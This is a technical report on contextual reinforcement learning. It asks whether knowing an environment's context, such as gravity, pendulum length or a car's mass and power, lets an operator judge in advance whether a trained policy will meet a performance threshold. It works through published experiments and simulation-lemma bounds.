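# Using Known Context to Judge Whether a Learned Policy Applies to a New Environment

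## What it means for a policy to apply to an environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a numerical score called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Engineers do much of this training in simulators, since real trials cost money and can break things. They then run the trained agent somewhere else, where gravity may be stronger, the floor slicker or the load heavier. Behaviour that worked in training often fails after such a change. Sometimes, though, the agent's operators know the new gravity or load before they run it. The question is whether they can use that knowledge to tell in advance that the learned behaviour will not do well enough there.

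### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

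One convenient example is *Lunar Lander*, a standard test problem in the widely used software library Gymnasium, which simulates a small spacecraft landing on a pad. The state is a list of eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. The four actions are firing the main engine, firing the left thruster, firing the right thruster, and doing nothing. The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and levels out, and falls by 0.3 points for every frame in which the main engine burns. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100.

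A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. The return is the total reward over one episode, which here means one descent. Many definitions also give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor below 1. Because the lander starts with a random push, the same policy earns different returns on different descents, so for most purposes the relevant quantity is the expected return, the average over that randomness. Gymnasium counts a descent as a solution if it scores at least 200.

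The eight numbers that describe the lander's state don't include gravity, which is a simulator setting adjustable between 0 and −12, with a default of −10. Two landers under different gravity can therefore be in the same state, fire the same engine, and end up in different places.

### Context

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) formalized this situation. A contextual MDP consists of a set C of contexts and a function that assigns an MDP to each context c. These MDPs share the same states and actions, but their transition functions, rewards and starting distributions may differ. Fixing the context picks out one environment instance. For example, a descent problem at 1.6 m/s², roughly the Moon's gravity, is one instance, and the same problem at 3.7 m/s², the gravity of Mars, is another.

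Hallak and colleagues argue for giving each context its own transition function instead of adding the context to the state of a single large MDP, as one could do by making gravity a ninth number in the state. A property that never changes during an episode splits the large MDP into pieces with no transitions between them, and separate transition functions describe the same thing more compactly. Their own interest was in hidden contexts, such as the age or gender of a website visitor, which the site has to infer from clicks. A lander's operator already knows the gravity because astronomers have measured it. In many practical cases, the context is only partly known. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the example of medical treatment, where the patient is the context and the medical history reveals part of it.

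Handling a new context is different from handling a new state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates the distinction with a video game whose levels are generated at random. Similarly, a lander's policy may handle every height and speed it can encounter under lunar gravity but never have been trained under any other gravity.

A context-oblivious policy, π(s), takes only the state as input, while a context-conditioned policy, π(s, c), also takes the context. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) points out that developers can train both kinds across the same range of contexts, but an oblivious policy has to settle on behaviour that works well on average because it has no information about which instance it is in. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the benefit of conditioning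 with a robot's joint friction, which a controller can use to determine how much torque a movement needs.

Knowledge of the context can also be used outside the policy. An operator who knows the gravity can decide whether to let the policy control the descent, even if the policy does not receive gravity as an input.

### Applicability and the two errors

Write J_c(π) for the expected return of policy π in context c, and let j be the performance threshold, the lowest expected return that the user will accept. Then π is applicable in c when

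J_c(π) ≥ j.

The applicability region of π is the set of all contexts where this holds. For a lander, it might be a range of gravities, though the definition does not guarantee a single unbroken range. The region depends on both the policy and the threshold j. If the user raises j, the region shrinks or stays the same.

An expected return can hide things that the user cares about. Suppose a policy lands nine times in ten for 260 points and crashes the tenth time for −120. Its expected return is 0.9 × 260 − 0.1 × 120 = 222, which is above a threshold of 200 despite a ten per cent crash rate. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2021), which introduced a library of familiar test problems with adjustable contexts, raised the lander's crash penalty from 100 to 10,000 points during testing to separate crashes from safe but clumsy landings. Under that penalty, this policy's expected return is −768.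 The other remedy is to set the threshold on the probability of failure, and call the policy applicable when it crashes in, say, no more than one descent in a hundred. The definitions work the same way with the inequality reversed.

A decision based on the context alone can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is using the policy in a context where it does not meet the threshold, and a false refusal is withholding it where it would have met the threshold. For the lander, a false acceptance risks losing the spacecraft, while a false refusal cancels a landing that would have gone well. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Both error rates are needed to judge a decision rule, because a rule can avoid every false acceptance by never allowing the policy to be used.

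Research on generalisation mostly reports expected return averaged over a distribution of contexts, which is the standard objective in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With j = 200, a lander that earns 280 under half of the gravities and 160 under the other half is inapplicable under half of the gravities, even though it averages 220. The generalisation gap, which is the average return on training contexts minus the average on test contexts, is even less informative here. The survey notes that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

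### Out of distribution, suboptimal, unsolvable

A policy may still apply to a context that is out of distribution, meaning outside the distribution from which the training contexts came. In the *CARL* lander experiment, Benjamins and colleagues drew 100 training gravities from a normal distribution with mean 3.7 m/s² and standard deviation 1.45. They counted a planet as in distribution if its gravity fell inside the central 95% of that distribution, from about 0.9 to 6.5 m/s², which includes the Moon but not Earth, at 9.8. This classification requires only the training distribution and the planet's gravity, whereas applicability depends on what happens when the policy runs. Some of the landers came down safely under Earth's gravity, and some crashed under gravities well inside the training range.

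A few safe landings do not show that a policy met any particular threshold. But gravity below the training range gives the craft more time to land, so an unfamiliar context can also be easier. There is evidence that policies can fail in familiar contexts, too. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), agents trained on a limited number of environments could fail dangerously in new ones from the same distribution, even after performing perfectly in training.

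Optimality is a separate matter again. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins and colleagues call a policy optimal for a contextual MDP only if it earns the highest achievable expected return in every single context. To measure how far a policy falls short, they define the optimality gap. With B_c for the best expected return that any policy could earn in context c, it is

OG = E[B_c − J_c(π)],

where the expectation runs over the contexts of interest. Before averaging, each context has its own gap, B_c − J_c(π), and a policy is applicable in c exactly when that gap is no larger than B_c − j. So the room for error varies with the context. Say the best possible lander earns 280 under lunar gravity and ours earns 230. The gap is 50, and with j = 200 the policy is applicable. Under some stronger gravity the best possible return might be 210 and ours 195. The gap has fallen to 15 and the policy is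 now inapplicable.

In practice B_c is usually unknown. Benjamins and colleagues estimate it by training a specialist agent on each context, but they acknowledge that a specialist may fall short of the best achievable performance, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they compared 64 specialists, one for each pole length, with a general agent trained on all 64 lengths without being told the length. The general agent trailed by at least 30 points in both the mean and the median, which they describe as not a huge decrease. It also finished around 40% fewer episodes, a figure that would matter much more to a user whose threshold concerned finished episodes.

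Near-optimality criteria have the same limitation. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) aims for an "(S, ε)-optimal" policy, where S is the set of contexts that can come up in testing and ε is the tolerated shortfall from the optimum. This criterion compares a policy with the best possible one, but an applicability threshold depends on what the user needs, which may be more than any policy can deliver.

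In that case B_c < j, and the instance is unsolvable at that threshold. In the *CARL* library, the lander's main engine power is a context feature that can be set as low as zero. With no main engine and only the default side thrusters to slow its fall, a lander under strong gravity will crash whatever its policy does. Benjamins and colleagues mention that extreme settings in their simulated pendulum experiments can lower the best achievable return until no agent could solve the instance. The policy is inapplicable in such a context, just as it is in one where the lander brakes too late. A better policy could correct late braking, but a lander without enough thrust needs a more powerful engine.

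### Why one policy may not serve two contexts

Even a well-trained policy can be inapplicable in a new context. Benjamins and colleagues show this with a contextual MDP of three states. The agent starts in S0 and chooses between actions a0 and a1, which take it to S1 or S2. In the first context, a0 leads to S1, which gives a reward of 10, while S2 gives 1. The second context changes the transitions, so a0 leads to S2 and a reward of 1. The third changes the rewards instead, so a0 still leads to S1 but the reward there is only 1. In both altered contexts, the agent must choose a1 to get the reward of 10.

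| Context | What changed | Return from a0 | Return from a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing (original) | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | where the actions lead | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | what the states pay | 1 | 10 |

A context-oblivious policy observes S0 in every row, so it must act the same way in all three contexts. If it chooses a0 with probability p, its expected return is 1 + 9p in context 1 and 10 − 9p in contexts 2 and 3. With a threshold of 8, the policy applies in context 1 only if p is at least 7/9, and in contexts 2 and 3 only if p is at most 2/9, so no value of p makes it apply in all three. A context-conditioned policy can choose a0 in context 1 and a1 in the other two, for a return of 10 in every context.

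If the threshold is lowered to 5.5, a coin flip (p = 1/2) is applicable in all three contexts because it earns exactly 5.5 in each, although it is not optimal in any of them. The optimality gap ranks the policies differently. If the three contexts are equally likely, always playing a1 has an average gap of 3, compared with 4.5 for the coin flip, even though it fails completely in context 1.

Benjamins and colleagues generalize this example. For any two contexts, either one oblivious policy is optimal in both, or there is at least one "conflict state", reachable in both, where the best action differs. An optimal policy is therefore only certain to exist if it can take the context as an input. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, quantify the loss. Suppose that in some shared state one action is better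 by at least δ in the first environment, and another action is better by at least δ in the second. Then any policy without context loses at least δ/2 at that state in one of the two, however much data it trains on. This is because a policy that picks the first action with probability p loses at least (1 − p)δ in the first environment and at least pδ in the second, and the larger of these is at least δ/2. In the three-state example δ is 9, so the minimum loss is 4.5, which is exactly the coin flip's shortfall. Han and Feng add that the same problem affects safety when the safe action differs between environments.

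It is less clear how often real tasks contain such conflicts. Irpan and Song (2019) argued in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that benchmark designers should rule them out by ensuring that a single policy is optimal across all training and test tasks. Landing a spacecraft under different gravities may have no such policy. At a given height and speed of descent, the right move may be to coast under lunar gravity but to fire the main engine under Earth's.

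A policy with memory can sometimes infer gravity from its observations. One frame of the lander's eight numbers is not enough, but two consecutive frames with the engines off are, because the craft's vertical speed changes between them by gravity multiplied by the elapsed time. Benjamins and colleagues accept that a single policy can succeed in this way when its observations implicitly encode the context, but they do not consider this reliable. It also doesn't help an operator who must decide whether to use the policy before the descent begins.

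That operator can do something simpler. With the threshold at 8, the applicability region of the policy that always plays a0 is context 1 alone. Someone who knows the context can use the policy there and withhold it in the other two, making no errors of either kind and retraining nothing. This is easy because the table of returns is available. For a real lander nobody has that table, and it is hard to find out enough about J_c(π) for a gravity at which the policy has never flown.

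### The challenge as Benjamins and colleagues posed it

The idea of using context for this decision goes back to the *CARL* paper, where Benjamins and colleagues listed six open challenges. One of them, in safe reinforcement learning, was whether context information could help decide if a policy applies to unseen instances. The text reappears almost word for word in Appendix G.5 of *Contextualize Me* under the title "High Confidence Generalization", which refers to algorithms that provide safety guarantees for how an agent will perform in test environments. Benjamins and colleagues suggest that an agent could use a bound on worst-case performance to decide whether its policy is applicable in an out-of-distribution context. They hope for such algorithms that base their confidence on the context, and they point to real deployments, where failures have serious consequences and contexts tend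 to change.

The appendix states the problem in one paragraph, without giving an algorithm, an experiment, or an explanation of where the worst-case bound would come from. It also describes the problem too narrowly, because it mentions only out-of-distribution contexts, and policies fail in familiar ones too.

A worst-case bound is a lower bound on J_c(π). If the bound is correct and is at least j for a given gravity, the operator can use the policy without risking a false acceptance. If the bound is below j, the policy may be inapplicable or the bound may be loose, so withholding the policy could be a false refusal. To establish that the policy will not perform acceptably, the operator needs an upper bound on J_c(π) below j, and the appendix does not mention one.

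## How performance changes as the context changes

In this report, a gate is a rule that accepts or refuses a policy based on the context alone. A gate can only work if the policy's performance depends on the context in some regular way. The simplest way to test this is to train a policy in one context, then change one feature of the context at a time and record how well the policy does.

### One feature at a time

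Benjamins and colleagues ran this experiment in the 2023 version of *Contextualize Me* with Pendulum, a test problem in which a weak motor must swing a rod upright and keep it there. They trained an agent on the default settings without showing it the context features, then multiplied each feature in turn by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2. Some features had no effect on performance across that range. For the maximum speed, the simulator's cap on how fast the rod rotates, performance changed abruptly at about 0.7 times the default of 8 radians per second.

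The physics of the pendulum suggests why. Let θ be the rod's angle from upright, g gravity, l and m the rod's length and mass, and u the motor's torque. The angular acceleration is

(3g / 2l) sin θ + (3 / ml²) u.

By default g is 10 and both l and m are 1, so gravity contributes up to 15. The simulator limits u to 2, so the motor contributes at most 6. The motor is too weak to lift the rod through the middle of the climb, so the rod has to enter that stretch fast enough to get through. Ignoring the simulator's finite time steps, it needs a speed of about 5.2 radians per second, or 0.65 times the default cap. No policy can swing the rod up from hanging with the cap at 0.6 times its default, but a good one can at 0.7. The threshold therefore probably marks the point where the task becomes unsolvable from most starting positions, and retraining would not change that.

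A cut-off like this is ideal for a gate, but only a fine sweep will find it. Testing the policy only at 0.5 and 1.0 times the default would not have shown whether 0.6 or 0.9 was safe. Benjamins and colleagues repeated the sweep on a simulated fish and several walking robots, with ten episodes per setting. In some of these tasks the default wind is zero and stays zero when multiplied, so a policy could pass the whole sweep and still fail in a light wind.

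### Combinations of features

Environments often differ in more than one feature. In another Pendulum experiment, Benjamins and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 contexts, drawn from normal distributions centred on the default values. When a single feature varied with a standard deviation of 10% of its default, training went almost as well as in the original task. At 50%, training could become much harder, depending on the feature. Performance also fell as they let more features vary together, starting with mass and adding length, time step, gravity and maximum speed.

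Benjamins and colleagues used CartPole, the pole-balancing task, to test whether the shape of the training set matters. They trained agents for 500,000 steps on contexts that differed in gravity and pole length. One training set filled a rectangle, with both features varying freely. Another consisted of narrow bands, where one feature varied widely and the other only a little. The last consisted of lines, where one feature varied and the other stayed at a single value. They then tested the agents on 100 new contexts from each region inside and outside these sets, and averaged the results over five training runs.

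Contexts with both features outside the training range were always the hardest. Inside the range, agents trained on the bands did best. Benjamins and colleagues attribute this to the rectangle being too wide to learn one good policy for, and the lines being too narrow. So two policies trained over the same range of gravities can perform differently within it.

The bands and lines also leave out some combinations of values. A new context may combine a gravity and a pole length that both appear in the training set, but never together. A gate that checks each feature against its own range would accept this context as familiar.

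An unfamiliar combination of context values can also produce a familiar environment. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that changes in gravity and pole length sometimes cancel out in their tests. This is only a conjecture, and their text attributes the result to CartPole while the figure captions name Pendulum. For Pendulum, the equation above shows that such changes can cancel exactly. Doubling both g and l leaves the gravity term unchanged, and cutting m to a quarter restores the motor term. A rod twice as long and a quarter as heavy, under twice the gravity, therefore moves exactly like the default rod. The reward depends only on angle, speed and torque, so a context-oblivious policy earns the same return in both contexts. A gate that refused the second context because all three values were far from their defaults would make a false refusal.

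### Easier and harder planets

In the 2021 *CARL* lander experiment, Benjamins and colleagues varied only gravity, training the agents on values around that of Mars. They trained five agents that received the gravity as an input and five that did not, and recorded 100 descents at each test gravity. Performance was closest to training levels on Mars and the Moon. The agents crashed more often on Earth, Neptune and Jupiter, although both kinds made some good landings on Earth and Neptune.

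The agents crashed least often on Pluto. Its gravity, about 0.6 m/s², is below the in-distribution range, but weaker gravity gives the agents more time to land. However, fewer descents on Pluto earned rewards as high as those on Mars and the Moon, probably because the agents burned fuel in anticipation of a harder landing. Pluto's ranking therefore depends on whether the user's threshold concerns crashes or fuel use.

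It matters whether gravity is above or below the training mean. Pluto's gravity is 2.1 standard deviations below it. A planet 2.1 standard deviations above it, with gravity of about 6.8 m/s², would be just as unusual but would leave the lander less time. Benjamins and colleagues add that performance differences between planets reflect both how hard each landing is and how well the policy transfers.

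*Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested lander policies that could not observe gravity, wind or turbulence. Under two training schedules, the policies landed successfully 89% and 88% of the time, with average rewards of about 247 and 253. Both averages are well above the 200 points that count as a solution in Gymnasium, even though more than one in ten descents failed. Deciding whether to use such a policy in a given environment would require knowing which winds or gravities caused the failures, and the overall rates don't show this.

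### A racing policy in unfamiliar cars

The 2021 *CARL* paper concluded that agents generalize well to new contexts within the training distribution but fail outside it. More recent results suggest that the second claim is too strong. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) used Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator with about 500 cars. An algorithm scored how unusual each car was, based on features such as mass, size, weight distribution and drivetrain. They trained on the more ordinary 80% and held out the rest, which included a racing kart and a pickup truck.

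The SPARC method trains two policies at once. An expert policy receives the car's features and compresses them into a short internal code. An adapter policy learns to estimate that code from the last 50 observations and actions. Only the adapter drives in the tests, so it has to infer the car's features from how the car responds.

| Track | Length | Training cars that finished a lap | Unseen cars that finished a lap |
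|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 5.1 km | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Nürburgring | 25.4 km | 95.9% | 89.0% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 1.1 km | 100% | 100% |

SPARC handled most of the unseen cars, but on the long and difficult Nürburgring it failed in 11% of them and in about 4% of the cars it had trained on. These figures are averages over three training runs.

SPARC's failures on the Nürburgring were concentrated in a minority of the unseen cars. Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver, and assign a score of 2.0 to any car that does not finish. SPARC's average for unseen cars is 1.12, but it falls to about 1.01 when the cars that did not finish are excluded. Most of the 12% gap therefore comes from those cars, and most unseen cars lapped nearly as fast as the built-in driver. A gate would have to identify in advance which cars would not finish.

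In a more controlled experiment, Grooten and colleagues varied the engine power and mass of a single racing car. They trained on values between 75% and 125% of the defaults and tested on a grid from 50% to 150%. SPARC finished in every setting inside the training range. Outside it, SPARC finished 99.9% of the time, failing once in 960 attempts (320 settings, three runs each). The other methods' failures clustered at high power and low mass, where a light car has more power than the policy can manage.

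An update to the game's simulated physics in March 2025 also provided an unplanned test. Grooten and colleagues took policies trained under the old physics and ran them on Grand Valley under the new physics. SPARC's success rate in its training cars fell from 100% to 98.3%. A simpler policy that saw only the current observation, with no history or car features, fell from 100% to 89.1% in training cars and from 93.2% to 74.8% in unseen ones. The cars' listed features had not changed, so a gate that relied on them would have accepted the same cars before and after the update.

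### Showing the context to the policy

A gate leaves the policy unchanged, but adding the context as an input produces a new policy with its own applicability region. That region is often but not always larger than the old one, and someone still has to find its boundary.

In the 2021 Pendulum experiments, Benjamins and colleagues compared agents that saw the context with agents that did not, using the widest variation, a standard deviation of 50%. Seeing the context improved performance when gravity, length or mass varied, but made little difference when the time step varied. When the maximum speed varied, both kinds of agent struggled, and the one that saw the context ended only slightly ahead. This may be because, by the earlier calculation, about a quarter of the maximum speeds drawn from that distribution fall below 0.65 times the default, where a policy cannot swing the rod up whether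 or not it knows the maximum speed.

How the context enters the network also matters. Benjamins and colleagues (2023) tested agents on a simulated walking task with varying viscosity, and those without the context failed more often. But only the agent that received the changing feature alone avoided a large drop in test performance, while the agent that received every feature, including the constant ones, had one. In an earlier version of the paper, a specialized network that processes the context separately before combining it with the state scored almost 200 points higher in Pendulum, at two of three levels of variation, than a network with the context simply appended to its input.

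Seeing the context did not always help. When Benjamins and colleagues varied the pendulum's length between 1 and 2.2 times its default, agents that saw the length and agents that did not had about the same average performance, with large differences between training runs. The agents that saw the length did better at some lengths not used in training, but the others did far better over another part of the range. Seeing the length had changed where the policy worked, which a comparison of averages alone would miss.

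In the racing experiments, Grooten and colleagues similarly compared a policy trained on the current observation alone with one trained on the observation plus the true context. Neither policy received any driving history. They made the same comparison on three simulated robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training.

| Test outside the training set | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
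| Grand Valley, unseen cars finishing | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Nürburgring, unseen cars finishing | 81.9% | 89.6% |
| Catalunya, unseen cars finishing | 100% | 85.3% |
| One car, new power and mass, settings finished | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| HalfCheetah robot, average return | 5,725 | 7,821 |
| Hopper robot, average return | 1,274 | 1,710 |
| Walker2d robot, average return | 2,496 | 2,325 |

The Walker2d and power-and-mass differences are within the noise. The Grand Valley and Catalunya results are harder to dismiss, because the policy with context had matched or beaten the context-oblivious policy in the training cars on every track. Grooten and colleagues suggest that driving history helped SPARC outperform the context-conditioned policy in the power-and-mass test. A lack of history cannot explain the two losses in the table, since neither policy had any. More likely, an unusual car gives the network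 context values that were absent from training, and its response to them is unpredictable. A context-oblivious policy never receives those values. For example, the long, light pendulum moves exactly like the default one, but a policy that receives the context gets three unfamiliar numbers and may act differently.

A gate built for a policy that does not receive the context is unsafe to reuse once the policy does receive it, even if average performance has improved.

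### Which simple rules hold up

The most obvious rule for a gate is to accept any context inside the training range and refuse all others. These experiments offer some support for it as a rough guide, since average performance was usually better inside the range than outside. In the power-and-mass experiment, the rule would have avoided every false acceptance of SPARC.

The rule does not guarantee success, even when the policy trained on the new context. If the threshold is finishing a lap and the gate accepts only training cars, about 4% of the cars it accepts on the Nürburgring will fail to finish. For RMA, an older method that Grooten and colleagues used for comparison, the figure is 12%. Some landers also crash under gravities well inside their training range. The CartPole training sets have gaps, so a rule that checks each feature separately would accept combinations that never occurred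 in training.

The gate's rejections are worse. On the same track, SPARC would have finished with 89% of the cars that the gate rejects, and on Catalunya it would have finished with all of them. In the power-and-mass experiment, the gate would reject 320 settings because of a single failure.

Cut-offs for individual features have better support, provided that they come from tests of the policy in question and apply in the direction that hurts performance. A minimum for the pendulum's speed cap makes sense, as does a maximum for the lander's gravity. Where features interact, a cut-off on the right combination should work better than separate limits. The racing failures at high power and low mass suggest limiting the ratio of power to mass. That ratio reaches about 1.7 times its default within the training range, and 3 times its default where the test grid combines the highest power with the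 lowest mass. At 150% power and 150% mass, the ratio equals its default, although both features are outside the training range. Nobody has tested a cut-off on this ratio, and the right limit would probably differ for another car.

Distance from the training contexts is a weaker guide to performance. It can support a worst-case bound on how much performance might drop, but it does not reliably predict where the policy will perform badly. Pluto was outside the lander's training range but had the fewest crashes. In the wind experiments, Walker2d's returns were highest in winds that pushed it forwards.

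## Bounding the loss in performance from the distance between contexts

Suppose engineers know from testing a policy's expected return in one context. If a new context barely changes the dynamics and rewards, the expected return cannot change much. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds this change. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who used it to study exploration.

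### Deriving the simulation lemma

Suppose the same policy runs in two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest difference between the two expected rewards at any state, and let ε_P be the largest L1 distance between the two next-state distributions. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, if a motor command works 99% of the time in one context and 98% in the other, and the motor otherwise stalls, the L1 distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

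Write V₁(s) and V₂(s) for the policy's value in each MDP, meaning its expected discounted return from state s. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state x:

V₁(s) = R₁(s) + γ Σₓ P₁(x|s) V₁(x),

and likewise for V₂. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σₓ P₂(x|s) V₁(x), gives

V₁(s) − V₂(s) = [R₁(s) − R₂(s)] + γ Σₓ [P₁(x|s) − P₂(x|s)] V₁(x) + γ Σₓ P₂(x|s) [V₁(x) − V₂(x)].

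The reward term is at most ε_R. The last term is γ times an average of value differences, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest value difference at any state.

The middle term takes one more step. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the return from earning a reward of 1 forever. Because both distributions sum to 1, subtracting the same constant from every value leaves the term unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint, 1/(2(1−γ)), leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−γ)) in size, so the term is at most γε_P/(2(1−γ)). Altogether,

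D ≤ ε_R + γε_P/(2(1−γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_P/(2(1−γ)²).

If the two contexts share a starting distribution, the expected return J also changes by at most this amount. If the starting distributions differ by an L1 distance of ε₀, the bound increases by ε₀/(2(1−γ)), by the same midpoint argument.

### How much difference the bound tolerates

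With γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 100. If the rewards are identical (ε_R = 0), the lemma bounds the loss at 4,950 × ε_P. A transition difference of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 5, while a difference of 0.02 gives about 99, which is too close to the maximum value to help an operator. The bound depends strongly on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the maximum value is 10, and the same difference of 0.02 gives a bound of only 0.9.

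Part of the problem is the derivation. Lobel and Parr point out that it charges for a fresh error of ε_P at every step, and these errors soon add up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_P/2)^t, which leads to

D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_P/2)).

| Transition difference ε_P | Loss permitted by the original lemma | Loss permitted by Lobel and Parr's bound |
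|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

The new bound never exceeds the maximum value, but it is still large, and Lobel and Parr prove that no tighter bound is possible using ε_R and ε_P alone. In the first MDP of their two-state example, the policy stays in a state with a reward of 1 at every step. In the second, each step carries a 1% chance of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The transition difference is only 0.02, yet the value drops from 100 to about 50. The operator of a lander worries about this same small chance of irreversible failure at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that people who build simulators should look for improvements in the training objective, not in tighter analysis of this kind.

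Knowing the range of possible values can tighten the bound. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with a general maximum value in place of 1/(1−γ), for rewards on other scales. The derivation uses only the width W of the range of possible values, so with identical rewards the loss is at most γε_P W/(2(1−γ)). For example, if a lander's discounted return from any state always lies within a range of 400 points, a transition difference of 0.001 at γ = 0.99 limits the loss to about 20 points.

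### From one tested context to a radius

To use the lemma as a gate, the operator has to convert a difference in context into differences in reward and transitions. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) supplies the usual assumption. It calls a contextual MDP smooth if, for any two contexts at distance d, the rewards differ by at most L_r d and the transition distributions by at most L_p d. The paper uses this assumption to share training data between neighbouring contexts, but it also works for judging a finished policy. Substituting into the lemma, the expected return changes by at most Kd, where

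K = L_r/(1−γ) + γL_p/(2(1−γ)²).

Suppose the policy earned J₀ in a tested context, and J₀ is above the threshold j. Then it is applicable in every context within the radius

r = (J₀ − j)/K.

The lemma limits how much performance can rise as well as how much it can fall, so it can also justify refusing to use the policy. If J₀ is below j, the policy is certain to miss the threshold in every context closer than (j − J₀)/K. Benjamins and colleagues did not include this upper bound on performance in their proposal.

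Suppose, as an invented example, that γ = 0.99 and that changing a lander's gravity by 1 m/s² leaves the rewards unchanged and changes the transition probabilities by at most 0.01. Then K is 49.5 per m/s². A policy that scores 90 out of 100 at 3.7 m/s², against a threshold of 80, is applicable from about 3.5 to 3.9 m/s². If it scored 60 instead, the operator could rule it out from about 3.3 to 4.1 m/s². Because J₀ is estimated from a limited number of test episodes, a careful operator would use its lower confidence limit to accept a policy and its upper confidence limit to reject one.

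The constants are sometimes easy to work out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) studies a model where each context is a set of weights that blends several base environments, motivated by medical treatment, where the context is a patient's age and body weight. Moving a fraction w of the weight from one base environment to another changes the transitions by at most w times the difference between the two. If that difference is 0.02, moving a tenth of the weight gives ε_P = 0.002, and the original lemma bounds the loss at about 10 out of 100. Gravity and friction rarely affect the dynamics this simply.

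### What the radius depends on

L_p and L_r have to cover the steepest change at every state the policy can reach and for every pair of contexts in question. Measurements from a finite set of contexts capture only the steepest change among those contexts. If the true constant is larger, the radius is too wide, and a supposedly certain acceptance can be wrong. Deriving the constants from equations of motion with known limits is safer than estimating them from samples.

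The distance also has to reflect how differently the environments behave. Adding a gravity difference to a mass difference requires a choice of units, and a poor choice makes the radius needlessly small in some directions. The long, light pendulum under doubled gravity is far from the default context by any ordinary measure, yet it behaves identically. Missing features are more dangerous, because they can make two different environments appear identical. After the racing simulator's physics update, for example, the distance between each car's old and new contexts was zero.

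The lemma compares the same policy in two environments, but a policy that takes the context as an input may also choose different actions in the new one. If its action probabilities change by an L1 distance of up to ε_π, the operator must add ε_π to the transition difference and ε_π/2 to the reward difference. With γ = 0.99, even ε_π = 0.001 increases the bound on the loss by about 5.

A more basic obstacle is that many simulators are deterministic. In a deterministic pendulum, slightly stronger gravity puts the rod in a slightly different next state. Each next state has probability 1 in its own context and 0 in the other, so the L1 distance is 2, however small the change in gravity. The original lemma then gives a bound of 9,900 on a loss that can be at most 100.

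The remedy is to measure how far the next state moves. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves such a bound for deterministic dynamics. Let ε_dyn be the largest distance between the two next states. Let L_f be the most by which one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two state-action pairs, L_π the most by which the policy can stretch the distance between two states when it converts them into actions, and L_r, in this formula, the steepest change in reward between nearby states and actions. The change in expected return is at most

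ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε_dyn / [(1−γ)(1 − γL_f(1+L_π))],

provided that γL_f(1+L_π) is below 1. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* proves a similar result for random transitions, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

That condition is hard to meet. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1, it requires L_π to be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly react to the state. The bound does not cover a controller that balances a pole, because such a controller has to react strongly. The condition also does not account for feedback that corrects errors, since it treats every reaction as one that could drive the two trajectories further apart.

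### Jumps in the dynamics

No finite constant exists if the dynamics jump as the context varies. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, built a set of tests around such jumps. In some, a hidden setting reverses the effect of every motor command, and in others it swaps two control channels. The tests pair these settings with ordinary features such as mass, arm length or pole length. An operator who knows the arm length but not the motor direction could compute a radius from the length alone, but that radius would include contexts where the policy pushes the arm away from its target.

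A policy can know the context and still act unsuitably in it. If one context requires pushing hard left and another requires pushing hard right, a network that blends the two responses may not push at all and fail in both. Benad and colleagues compared a policy that received the true context as an extra input with one that inferred the context from recent experience and used it to generate some of the network's weights. The second policy scored 11.5% higher on average in held-out contexts.

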